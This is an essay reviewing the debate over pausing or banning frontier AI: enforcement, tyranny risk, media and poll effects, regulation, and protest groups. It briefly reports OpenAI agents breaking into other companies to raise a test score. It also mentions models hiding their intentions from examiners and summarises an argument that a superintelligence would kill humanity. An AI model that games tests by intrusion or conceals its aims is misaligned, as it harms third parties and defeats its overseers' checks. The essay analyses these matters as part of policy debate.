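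Barnett thought that governments would extend an AI pause by default, because nobody knew how to prove an AI system safe. A model might hide its intentions even under close examination. Governments would also fear the sudden jump in capabilities that could follow a long pause. He acknowledged that other moratoriums had ended quickly, including biologists' voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research. That one ended once the biologists agreed on safety rules, but AI developers may take longer to find rules that everyone trusts.

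In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom writes that a pause could also drag on because a government might put off the launch each time the date arrived, like a swimmer hesitating at the edge of cold water. The people in charge might also always be healthy enough to gain from waiting a few more decades, even as other people died. Competition would normally prevent endless delay, so Bostrom worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

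Ending the pause automatically on a fixed date would reduce this danger, but many supporters want a pause with no fixed end date. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin in an interview that he prefers a moratorium because development would not resume until society decided that it should. This condition would protect people from a restart before the technology is safe, but it would also let whoever makes the decision refuse indefinitely, which is what Barnett feared.

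### Watching chips instead of people

A few manufacturers make the advanced chips used in frontier training, so governments could watch those companies and their largest customers without watching everyone else. Ord suggests chips that report their location, physical inspections and matching cuts in computing power. Whether or not they work, these methods need far less surveillance than Bostrom's freedom tags.

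Governments also control nuclear material without a world government or a police state. Manheim made a similar comparison in 2023, arguing that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had mostly worked and that he could think of hardly any treaties that had backfired. The comparison is useful for the early years of a pause, when only large sites matter, but less useful later, because no improvement in method has allowed people to make a nuclear bomb without nuclear material, whereas AI developers need less compute every year. Hanson expects that they will soon also be able to build powerful AI with other kinds of chips.

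Chips that people already own are another difficulty, because controls on production don't affect them. As the cap fell, some of them would eventually be powerful enough for forbidden training. Governments could buy back or register these chips while they were still few and expensive. This would delay the need to search for small owners, but only while chips remained scarce and methods improved slowly.

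The use of force would also depend on who broke the rules. Readers of Yudkowsky's article pointed out that Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, and that neither attack led to a full-scale war. Another reader replied that Israel had nuclear weapons and its targets did not. A coalition could perhaps threaten a small country in the same way, but it could not safely bomb a data centre in China or the United States. A pause would therefore bind those two only with their consent, and a world authority would have little power over them without it.

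### Exempting governments and armies

Some critics fear a selective pause, in which governments would stop private companies and the public from developing advanced AI but continue themselves, perhaps with a few favoured contractors. This would concentrate control of AI in a few governments, or a few companies working for them, even without a world authority.

A commenter using the name Rudi C made this argument in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay. He thought the regulations being considered in 2024 already favoured a selective pause, and he pointed to the history of nuclear development. He expected closed development of AI to end in totalitarian rule. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a related worry in the same discussion. He thought regulation strict enough to satisfy the most pessimistic people could lead to catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments turned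 out to be worse than companies at aligning AI.

Kokotajlo replied that most people campaigning for a pause wanted to stop the leading companies too. But he agreed that the rules then under discussion, which centred on safety tests, could easily end up exempting those companies, and said this was part of why he had left OpenAI. He thought one advantage of a pause was its simplicity, since companies would find a plain ban harder to manipulate than a complicated set of rules.

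Bostrom warns that exempting national security work from a pause could move AI development from civilian companies to the armed forces, where it would probably focus more on destructive uses. The public and elected politicians would see less of it. A small group could find it easier to use AI to stage a coup, and the military might do alignment research less competently.

An exemption like this seems likely, because governments rarely apply their own restrictions to national security work. Yudkowsky's proposal rules it out, and Bostrom thinks an international ban with effective inspections might avoid the militarisation that an exemption would bring. But such a ban would need far more enforcement, and he thinks it would be more likely to become permanent or to lead towards global totalitarianism. Supporters of a pause therefore have to choose between strengthening the governments they exempt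 and giving somebody the power to inspect armies.

Bostrom sees fewer dangers in a surgical pause that the leading developer makes alone, because it needs no enforcement and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He also suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI data centres were idle. During the suspension, the two countries would be deciding for the rest of the world. But they would not need to monitor small developers, so the argument about tyranny probably applies less to this than to any other form of international pause.

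### Tyranny without a pause

AI could also concentrate power if nobody pauses, and a fair comparison has to count that risk. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, wrote in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay that he had arguably lived under totalitarian rule and that his parents certainly had. He believes that human-level AI will make totalitarianism more likely, and he supports a pause partly to give people time to work out how to prevent that. Kokotajlo also thought that some kinds of AI regulation would reduce the risk.

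AI could help a dictator by replacing the large numbers of officials, informers and soldiers that past rulers needed, which would remove the check that any of them might refuse an order. AI would also supply the tools for enforcing a world police state, since Bostrom expects constant surveillance to become affordable partly because AI can analyse the recordings. Better AI will therefore make the wearable surveillance devices he calls "freedom tags" cheaper, whether or not anyone uses them to enforce a pause.

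Rudi C accepted that AI might make totalitarianism more likely, but thought it could also make individuals harder to control if it helped attackers more than defenders. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful lock-in no higher for a halt than for light regulation. If they are right, a halt might add little to the existing risk. They favour a halt, which gives them a reason to take that view, but critics who assume there is no such risk without a pause have a weaker case.

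### Weighing tyranny against catastrophe

Let *C*₀ be the chance of an AI catastrophe without a halt and *C*₁ the chance with one. Let *T*₀ and *T*₁ be the chances of lasting tyranny without a halt and with one, and let *b* be how bad tyranny is compared with a catastrophe. If *b* is 1, the two are equally bad. Leaving aside other costs, a halt is worthwhile if

*C*₀ − *C*₁ > *b* × (*T*₁ − *T*₀).

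Suppose, for illustration only, that a halt cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 12% but raises the chance of tyranny from 5% to 10%, and that tyranny is 0.8 times as bad as catastrophe. The 5-point rise in tyranny risk is then as bad as a 0.8 × 5 = 4 point rise in catastrophe risk. This is less than the 8-point reduction, so the halt is worthwhile. If the halt raised the chance of tyranny to 17% instead, the added risk would be equivalent to 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 points, and the halt would do more harm than good. The harm and benefit are equal when the halt adds 10 points of tyranny risk.

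Belrose and Kokotajlo would use very different numbers in this calculation. In 2023 Belrose put the risk from failed alignment at 1–2%, so a halt could lower it by at most 2 percentage points. If a successful halt raised the risk of tyranny by 30 points, it would be worthwhile only if tyranny were less than about one-fifteenth as bad as an AI catastrophe. Kokotajlo thought in 2024 that even a one-year pause at the right moment would improve the chances of a good outcome by at least 10 points. Even if tyranny were as bad as an AI catastrophe, that pause would be worthwhile unless it raised the risk of tyranny by 10 points or more, which is hard to imagine in a year.

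People also disagree about *b*. Rudi C would rather see humanity go extinct than live in a stagnant totalitarian state, which puts *b* above 1. Someone who thinks even a very durable tyranny might eventually fall would put it well below 1, because extinction is permanent. But Belrose and Kokotajlo disagree mainly because they assign different probabilities, and they would still disagree at any plausible value of *b*. If unpaused AI is more likely than a halt to produce a tyranny, *T*₁ − *T*₀ is negative, and a halt is worthwhile even if it barely lowers the chance of catastrophe.

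Delay also does harm. Barnett noted in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay that about 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence could have saved all of those people, each year of delay is about as bad as adding 0.7 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. In the first example above, a five-year halt would then be barely worthwhile, with harms of 4 + 3.5 = 7.5 points against a benefit of 8. A six-year halt would do more harm than good, at 8.2 points. This calculation counts only people alive now. Giving weight to future generations would make the delay matter less, and extinction and permanent tyranny matter more.

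Barnett said in 2023 that he would prefer even a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he found the arguments for catastrophe too abstract. He said GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. OpenAI's agents have since broken into other companies to raise a test score, which shows that a model can understand what people want and still do something else. This is the kind of concrete evidence he found lacking, but it is far from showing that a catastrophe is imminent.

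Waiting for clear proof is also risky because governments would need years to build a reliable enforcement system. They could build one in advance and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on. He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use the system, and showing officials only the information they need. Inspectors enforcing a pause, for example, might learn the size of a training run but not what the model was for. Such safeguards would lower *T*₁ without weakening the pause, though Bostrom leaves open how likely they are to work.

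## Effects on news coverage, public opinion and the first AI rules

No government has imposed a pause, so nobody has yet had to build a system to enforce one, or the safeguards that system would need. But within two years of the 2023 letters, governments had held summits, set up institutes to test AI models and written their first rules for frontier models. It is unclear how much the letters contributed, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the first letter, and its rapid, widespread use could have led to much of the same press coverage, worry and legislation without any letter.

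### News coverage

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI that 18 of the most visited English-language news sites published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Software labelled the kinds of situation each sentence about AI described, and the share of labels for warnings tripled. Two people read 400 randomly chosen sentences about danger, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%.

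Much of this increase came from specific dangers such as fraud, which ChatGPT had made easier. But the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count, and the letters may have contributed to that. The Future of Life Institute's letter appeared about two-thirds of the way through the second period, and the extinction statement appeared a day before it ended. Ryazanov and colleagues compared each period as a whole, so their figures cannot separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's, and they make no claim about causes.

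*Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), an informal survey of British newspapers, found about 200 articles between 2007 and June 2023 that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". In the wider English-language press, interest had been rising since about 2017. Nerlich describes an explosion of interest in 2023 and lists the March letter as one of several triggers, along with Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement.

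Extinction remained a minor theme in news about AI's risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found societal risks in 50.9% of the North American coverage it examined and existential risks in 6.7%. Existential risks appeared in 9.0% of the European coverage. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that in Sweden, articles about short-term risks increased most from January 2023, while those about long-term risks rose only modestly. These figures are hard to reconcile with the complaint that the letters drove present harms out of the news.

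### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Gebru and her colleagues had made that complaint about attention in general. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether it holds for individual readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

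One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so the groups would see different content in the same tone. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

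The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June increase was statistically uncertain.

In the May experiment, the extinction headlines lowered participants' ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This was the only sign that the headlines distracted people from those harms, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The larger June experiment found no such effect. Participants consistently thought that AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

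*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on institutions as an open question, because reading five headlines once is very different from following months of coverage, and most readers do not decide what governments regulate or what foundations fund. The evidence from late 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models. Two days later, ten American foundations announced plans to spend more than $200 million on AI in the public interest. But at the British AI summit that week, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one dealt with effects on society.

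### Public opinion

Polls have repeatedly found that many more Americans favour slowing AI than oppose it, though the questions differ. YouGov (2023) asked about a pause within a week of the Future of Life Institute's letter becoming public. AI Impacts, a research group, compiled other polls from that year, including one for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution. In September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by The Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, conducted one of the latest polls, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

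| Poll | Question | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | Support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after a sentence about the letter and its fears | 20,810 US adults | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| YouGov, mid-April 2023 | The same pause, in three different wordings | US adult citizens | 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 2023 | Support for "a legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research | Americans | 49% support, 25% oppose |
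| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Whether superintelligence should wait until it is shown to be safe and controllable | 2,000 US adults | 64% say it should |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 2,140 US adults from a randomly recruited panel; margin of error 2.9 points | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The first YouGov question may have pushed people towards supporting a pause, because it mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity" but gave no opposing view. YouGov tested this in its second poll. Support was 58% among people who read no background, 61% among those who read the case for a pause and 60% among those who read both sides. Reading the supporters' case added about three percentage points at most. The gap between the two polls was larger, although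 their supportive wording was similar, so how YouGov sampled people or offered answers probably mattered more than the background.

Support was lower still for a pause enforced by law, even in a poll conducted for a group that wants such a pause. The difference may be due to the sample, or some people who like the idea of a pause may not want a government to impose it.

Few people in 2023 saw AI as the most serious threat to humanity. In YouGov's mid-April poll, about 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war, which each concerned 66%.

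By 2026, majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) wanted slower AI development. A CBS News poll published in September, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten people said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

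None of these polls can show that a campaign changed anyone's mind, because each was conducted only after a letter had appeared. A question that the Pew Research Center has repeated in the same words is a better guide. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. The rise fits the timing of the letters, but also that of ChatGPT's spread and companies' rush to release rivals. In *Preliminary survey results*, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023) planned a longer comparison with a panel of Americans who had answered the same question in 2018. That could measure how opinion changed over five years, but not whether a letter published near the end of that period caused the change.

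Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are better evidence of causation because participants were randomly assigned the headlines they read. The results suggest that warnings about extinction make readers take the danger slightly more seriously, at least for a few minutes. To measure the effect of a real campaign, researchers would need to send its material to randomly chosen people or towns, then poll both those who were sent it and those who weren't again months later.

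Public concern gives politicians only a weak reason to act if voters don't expect either party to do better. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

### The Bletchley summit and the safety institutes

A year after the Future of Life Institute's letter, Aguirre listed Biden's executive order, the British summit and the European Union's AI Act as progress. He placed them in the same twelve months as the letter but did not say that it caused them. There is good evidence linking the summit to the extinction statement of May 2023, but much less linking it to the earlier request for a pause.

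When the statement appeared, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that people would be concerned by it and that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. He announced the summit eight days later. In a speech the week before the summit, he quoted the statement's single sentence in full. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had quoted the same sentence to the European Parliament in September. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic essay defending attention to extreme risks, notes that the subject had by then reached "surprising tables", including those in the White House and Downing Street.

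These quotations show that the statement gave politicians a respectable way to talk about extinction, as its organisers had intended. But Sunak might have acted even without it. In April he had already announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models, partly to make Britain a leader in the field. On 24 May, before the statement came out, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to discuss AI's risks.

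The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models but set no limits on training. Britain turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced one of its own. The institutes could test models that companies chose to share but had no power to block a release. Governments therefore learned more about frontier models but gained very little control over them, and nobody came close to creating a world authority.

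At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. This was in principle a conditional pause, but each company would choose its own limits and judge whether a model exceeded them.

### Compute thresholds in Washington and Brussels

Biden's order required developers to tell the US government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold no known model had yet crossed, and to share the results of their safety tests. They also had to report very large computing clusters. In its letter, the Future of Life Institute had asked governments to track highly capable AI systems and "large pools of computational capability". The order did part of this but did not cite the letter. The White House had published principles for AI in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and had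 obtained voluntary safety promises from leading companies in July 2023.

Biden's concern about AI may also have had sources other than the open letters and campaigns. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told The Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI while at Camp David, and that it had given him more to worry about. Reed also said Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and learned about voice cloning.

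The March letter's best-documented link to legislation is in the EU. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published an open letter in response. They included Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, who led the Parliament's work on the Act. The twelve rejected some of the March letter's more alarmist statements but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised to add rules for very powerful AI to the Act and asked von der Leyen and Biden to convene a global summit.

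The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which put it above the European threshold and below the American one. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. They did not limit training compute, so a developer that complied could keep training larger models.

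Even here, the letter was one of several influences. The European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, and by December 2022 governments had agreed to add general-purpose AI to it. The Future of Life Institute was already lobbying for this before its letter. The original proposal classified AI by its uses, and ChatGPT then made the gap in this approach obvious because a chatbot has many uses. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules for such models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups. Negotiators agreed on the threshold as a compromise in the final talks that December.

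### California's veto and the turn to competition

The sponsors of California's SB 1047 included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

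The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Companies had also warned him that the bill would hurt an industry centred in California, and he had said publicly that he worried about its chilling effect. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

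President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. At an international summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*.

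This turn had causes other than a reaction to exaggerated warnings, which is how some critics of the campaigns explain it. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order, as part of a wider programme of deregulation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones and seemed far cheaper to train, which strengthened the argument that the United States could not risk slowing down. The turn was also incomplete. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, so states could continue to regulate.

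### Publicity, credibility and the backlash

Some critics think the warnings mainly helped AI companies. An essay in Undark suggests that people who profit from AI prefer to talk about a hypothetical threat because this costs them far less than dealing with the harms their products already cause. Other critics say talk of extinction attracted investors.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that faster development then made people worry about extinction. The dates support this, since Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the first letter. American television stations began running almost daily stories about chatbots around early 2023, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, which quotes a media ethicist complaining that companies'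 own claims tend to lead the coverage. Companies were therefore already getting plenty of free publicity. They may have gained a little more from the extinction statement, which several of their heads signed, but most of them fought SB 1047, a bill motivated by the same fears.

Some campaigners also lost credibility when no disaster followed the warnings. Nerlich reports that in June 2023 many newspapers carried a warning from an adviser to Sunak that AI could become powerful enough to kill many people within two years. He meant that AI might be able to do this, not that it would, but many readers must have missed the difference. By June 2025 there had been no such catastrophe.

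This seems to have harmed campaigners more among politicians than among the public, whose concern in the Pew polls hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee still thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

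Aguirre replies that the time to slow AI development is before a disaster becomes unavoidable. He is right that the absence of a disaster so far is only weak evidence about more capable models. But campaigners could give the same reply after every year without a disaster, so they need evidence that people can check before one happens. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 provided such evidence, more than three years after the first letter.

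The most politically damaging charge was regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen compared AI campaigners to the Baptists who supported the American ban on alcohol, and AI companies to the bootleggers who profited from it. He argued that sincere campaigners would win the rules and large companies would use them to keep out competitors. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* criticizes journalists for rarely explaining how much the rationalist and effective altruist communities had shaped the debate about AI risk. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* accuses some critics of AI of using scare tactics that crowd out reasoned debate.

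Trump administration officials took up the accusation in 2025. In Paris, Vance warned governments to be suspicious when large established companies asked for safety regulation. In October, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering".

Andreessen's fear was reasonable in the spring of 2023. In May, Altman proposed to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Licences can easily keep out newcomers, which would have strengthened control by a few companies. But Congress never created the agency, and in 2024 Aguirre complained that large technology companies were lobbying aggressively against regulation. He also argued that good rules can help an industry, as federal safety rules helped air travel, and that an accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 could damage AI far more than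 regulation could.

The rules governments adopted do little to support the charge. The European threshold and SB 53 put their heaviest duties on the largest developers and leave most start-ups alone. A newcomer would face those duties only once it was training frontier models, when compliance would cost little compared with the chips. The charge is stronger against proposals to require permission to train or publish a model, such as those the Future of Life Institute made after the extinction statement, because a regulator could then refuse a newcomer outright.

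## From a temporary pause to a ban on superintelligence, 2023 to spring 2026

No rule that governments had adopted by the end of 2025 stopped a company from training a larger model. Campaigners who wanted such a rule had already given up asking companies for a six-month pause. They instead asked governments for pauses with no end date, and later for a ban, and looked for allies in trade unions, churches and both major American parties. These measures would last much longer than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter but would restrict less. The letter would have paused the training of every model more powerful than GPT-4, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have allowed every model that companies released over the following two years.

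### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The group's first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its volunteers later gathered outside the Bletchley summit, in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit, and outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the Future of Life Institute, whose letter inspired the group's name, is now its largest single funder. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a separate organisation.

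In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty among all UN member states that would ban training any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety was guaranteed. PauseAI defined "more powerful" as more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. An international agency would approve releases, and also new training runs for models above a certain size, for which PauseAI suggested one billion parameters. This threshold is so low that the agency would have been supervising universities and small firms from its first day. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which one chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second completes in about three and a half days.

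Such an agency would be a world authority. PauseAI also thinks superintelligence is too powerful for any one company or country to control, and wants it under "strong democratic control". But PauseAI doesn't explain in the proposal how voters would control the agency.

The headline demand in the next version, from PauseAI (2025), was a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems, with no mention of GPT-4. But the 2024 proposal had accepted that the alignment problem might be unsolvable, in which case the pause would never end.

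Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Both had belonged to PauseAI until Elmore expelled them for wanting to break the law in protests. Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban AI that is smarter than humans, even if it is proven safe. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares Stop AI's civil disobedience to that of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

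Stop AI planned a sit-in at OpenAI's gate for 21 October 2024. Its press release claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop AI development by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. An organiser was more cautious in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, saying that a small blockade could be a persistent nuisance to the company, but that stopping AI development would require many communities to act together.

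In September 2025 three men went on hunger strike, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, taking only vitamins and electrolytes, and called on its staff to stop work. A supporter argued in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* that Anthropic was a good target because many of its employees already worried about safety and might start arguing among themselves. In London, Michaël Trazzi made a similar appeal to Google DeepMind in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*.

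Stop AI then fell into disarray for a time. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. He had allegedly assaulted another leader of the group during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been nonviolent.

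On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and left when told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows both groups critically, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody advocates violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the groups' mere existence, and warned that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. Two incidents are too few to settle whether the groups contribute to violence. The suspect's posts show that he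 was drawn to the forums before he was accused of violence, but they don't establish that what he read there made him violent. Kirchner's case is harder for the campaigns to dismiss because he had helped lead one.

### Do radical protests help moderate ones?

Stop AI hoped to mobilise 3.5% of Americans, according to The Register's *We meet the protesters who want to ban Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). That is about 12 million people. The figure matches a finding by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth about campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government or win independence. None failed after at least 3.5% of the population had joined at its peak, though Chenoweth later identified two exceptions. Governments fall when soldiers and officials stop obeying them, but an AI company doesn't depend on soldiers and officials in the same way. Even 12 million American protesters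 would also have no direct power over a Chinese AI company.

Research on radical groups within a movement applies more closely to Stop AI and PauseAI. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with nearly 2,800 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when the same movement had a radical one, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical tactics had this effect, but radical aims did not.

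Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory when they surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The survey had no comparison group that missed the news, so it is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments.

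Other experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that blocking roads and vandalism made people less supportive of the movement responsible. Both findings can hold if a radical group loses support for itself while making more moderate groups look better. Violence carries a larger risk. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that nonviolent ones helped the Democrats in nearby counties, while violent ones pushed white voters towards the Republicans.

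Nobody seems to have repeated this work with AI groups. The comparison can help PauseAI only if people can tell it apart from Stop AI, which is doubtful because the names are so similar and most people have probably heard of neither. After the attack on Altman's home, Elmore, who was on her way to a peaceful demonstration in Washington, had to answer questions about a man she had no reason to think was involved with her group.

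*Go Mobilize* looks for lessons in the protests against genetically modified crops, drawing on a survey of six historians. Its author, who had joined several AI protests, was fairly confident about the history but less so about the lessons for AI, partly because little research exists on AI protest groups. The crop protests coincided with a halt in European Union approvals of new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. But Europe could refuse a crop without anyone else's agreement, and shoppers could refuse to buy it. A European halt to AI training would leave the leading American and Chinese companies free to continue.

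### The case for an indefinite halt

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that training gives an AI system drives that match its makers' intentions only loosely. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. A superintelligence with such drives would want energy and materials for its own purposes, and people would die because they were in the way, not because it hated them. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they couldn't learn from the first failure with a superintelligence because it would kill everyone.

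The argument depends mostly on its last step. If lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, as Nora Belrose expected, researchers can make their mistakes while they are still survivable. Yudkowsky and Soares think a strong system will differ in the respects that matter. Nobody can test this without building one, and their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses far more certainty than the evidence supports.

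Anyone who accepts the argument has little use for a pause of fixed length. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI researcher presented a draft treaty and cited the coming book as a core motivation. Superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, so the treaty must cover the world. Some rival plans would leave only a couple of months for safety work. The book suggests making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A limit that low would put small businesses under a world authority immediately, even before better methods lowered the cap.

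### Red lines by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN on 22 September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses of AI and which AI systems to prohibit, and on how to enforce the prohibitions. The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, now list more than 300 prominent signatories and more than 90 organisations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer both signed. So did several leading Chinese researchers and the Chinese AI company Z.ai, all of whom an American campaign for a pause would have struggled to recruit.

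So many people could sign partly because the call endorses no particular red line. The organisers' examples include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that nobody can shut down. Another example would forbid systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". A company could comply by having a manager approve each round of automated research, so this red line might not slow recursive self-improvement at all.

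For enforcement, the organisers suggest a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international body that checks compliance. Most of the power would stay with national governments. A ban on mass surveillance would also limit what those governments could do with AI, a restraint missing from most proposals for a pause.

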